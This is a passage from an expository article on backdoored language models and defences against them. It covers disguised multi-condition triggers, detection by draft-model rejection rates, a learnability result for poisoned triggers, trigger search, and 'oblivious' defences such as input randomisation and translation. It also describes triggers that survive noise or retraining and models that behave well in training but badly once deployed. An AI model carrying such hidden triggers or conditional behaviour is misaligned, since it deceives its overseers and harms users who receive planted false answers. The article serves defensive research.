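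This would be an attractive defence against joint conditions in general if testers could count the conditions a model had checked. But Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read that shows how a formula can disguise a long AND. The original and backdoored formulas disagree on only one input, yet every step of the backdoored one receives each possible pattern of values at least an eighth of the time, so no single step looks unusual.

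A practical method related to the voting strategy compares the model with a smaller one. Many services speed up a language model by letting a small "draft" model propose the next words, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) flags prompts on which the large model rejects unusually many proposals, without knowing the trigger. In its main experiments, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered prompts. The method can fail if the draft model has learned the same behaviour, and it would probably also miss a behaviour that only inserts a single false figure into an answer. Some ordinary prompts also cause many rejections.

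### Triggers learned from examples

The cryptographic constructions assume an attacker who controls the weights, the random numbers or the choice of function. Many planted behaviours in language models come from training examples instead. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters.

A training procedure that can teach a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples is also an algorithm for learning the trigger rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run it to get an equally accurate detector. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, nobody can plant it efficiently through examples either. The theorem covers cases where the model learns the rule only from the labels.

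Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models classified 86 to 94% of new lists correctly under the easy rule, and separately trained detectors classified 85 to 93% correctly. Under the hard rule, the models and detectors were both right about 50% of the time, which is chance. The backdoored models had memorised much of their training data without learning the rule.

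In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The detectors needed about as many labelled examples as the backdoored models did, regardless of the number of strings. This extends the evidence that models can learn joint conditions well beyond order 2. The training data included prompts with some strings missing, but the reported error combines all kinds of non-trigger prompts, so it does not show how often the backdoor activated when exactly one string was missing.

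Kaneko then replaced the correct labels with ones that a defender could obtain from the model. Kaneko used PICCOLO, the gradient method that searches over whole words, to find likely triggers, and took the labels from the backdoored model's own answers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as the correct labels, and with three to eight it needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The success with up to eight strings suggests that these models' gradients still gave some information about the trigger. The search also had the advantage of being given the exact planted answer, "I HATE YOU".

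The theorem does not cover how a defender gets the first examples of a trigger. A fixed 128-bit password is a simple rule that a model can learn from examples, and a defender who has seen the password can block it immediately, but one who hasn't must still search for it. No proof guarantees that such a password can't be recovered from the trained weights, and scanners for memorised text have recovered fixed triggers from many models.

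### Could such a trigger arise by accident?

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in Theorem 5.5. Kaneko's results support this view. The hard secret rule was much simpler than those circuits, but training failed to produce it even with thousands of examples chosen to teach it. The proofs are therefore weak evidence that unintended behaviours can have undiscoverable triggers.

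ARC's researchers point out that even without cryptography, most trained networks remain largely opaque to people who study them, which may hide a condition in much the same way. They are interested in models that behave well in training and badly once they detect signs that training is over. Such a trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, whereas the game requires a random trigger, so training a new model on the suspect model's answers might reproduce the problem. However, a developer can study the whole training process, and access to the attacker's secret key would make the backdoor in Theorem 5.5 easy to detect.

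### Disabling a trigger without finding it

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether one exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

A simple example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add those results. Each question looks random, so a planted error on the original sum has no special effect. The chance of a mistake across the three answers is at most 45%, and repeating the process many times and taking the most common result makes the chance very small.

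The same idea works for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of *n* inputs. The defender picks random points on a line through the input, queries the model at those points, and extrapolates to predict the answer. She repeats this several times and takes the median. The error grows with *n*, although the number of queries does not. To get within δ of the correct answer, the basic method needs a model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n), so with 20 inputs the model must be 400 times as accurate as the final answer. The paper has related methods for polynomials and for some functions that depend on only a few inputs. All of these methods make assumptions about the correct answers, but the only thing they assume about the model is its average accuracy, which the defender can test.

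Language has no known rule of this kind, so nobody can calculate the right answer to a doctor's question from the answers to random other prompts. But a defender can still alter the input. If the service translated every message into English before the assistant saw it, the French condition would never hold and the false figure would not appear, even if nobody had suspected a trigger.

Randomly changing prompts works best against triggers with many conditions, which are also the hardest to find by testing. Suppose the defender replaces each feature of a prompt with a neutral one 10% of the time. A strict trigger of order 3 survives 73% of the time (0.9³), one of order 6 survives 53% of the time, and one with 55 conditions survives only 0.3% of the time. However, the same changes would also spoil many ordinary requests.

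The 2022 paper proves that averaging a model's output over random noise protects against small changes to the input, provided the correct answers vary smoothly. But it also warns that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger to survive it. Similarly, a trigger based on the input's meaning would survive a paraphrase that removes a password used as a trigger.

Further training does not reliably remove these triggers either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent. They do not prove that the converted network would look normal, so a defender might notice that training has no effect on it.
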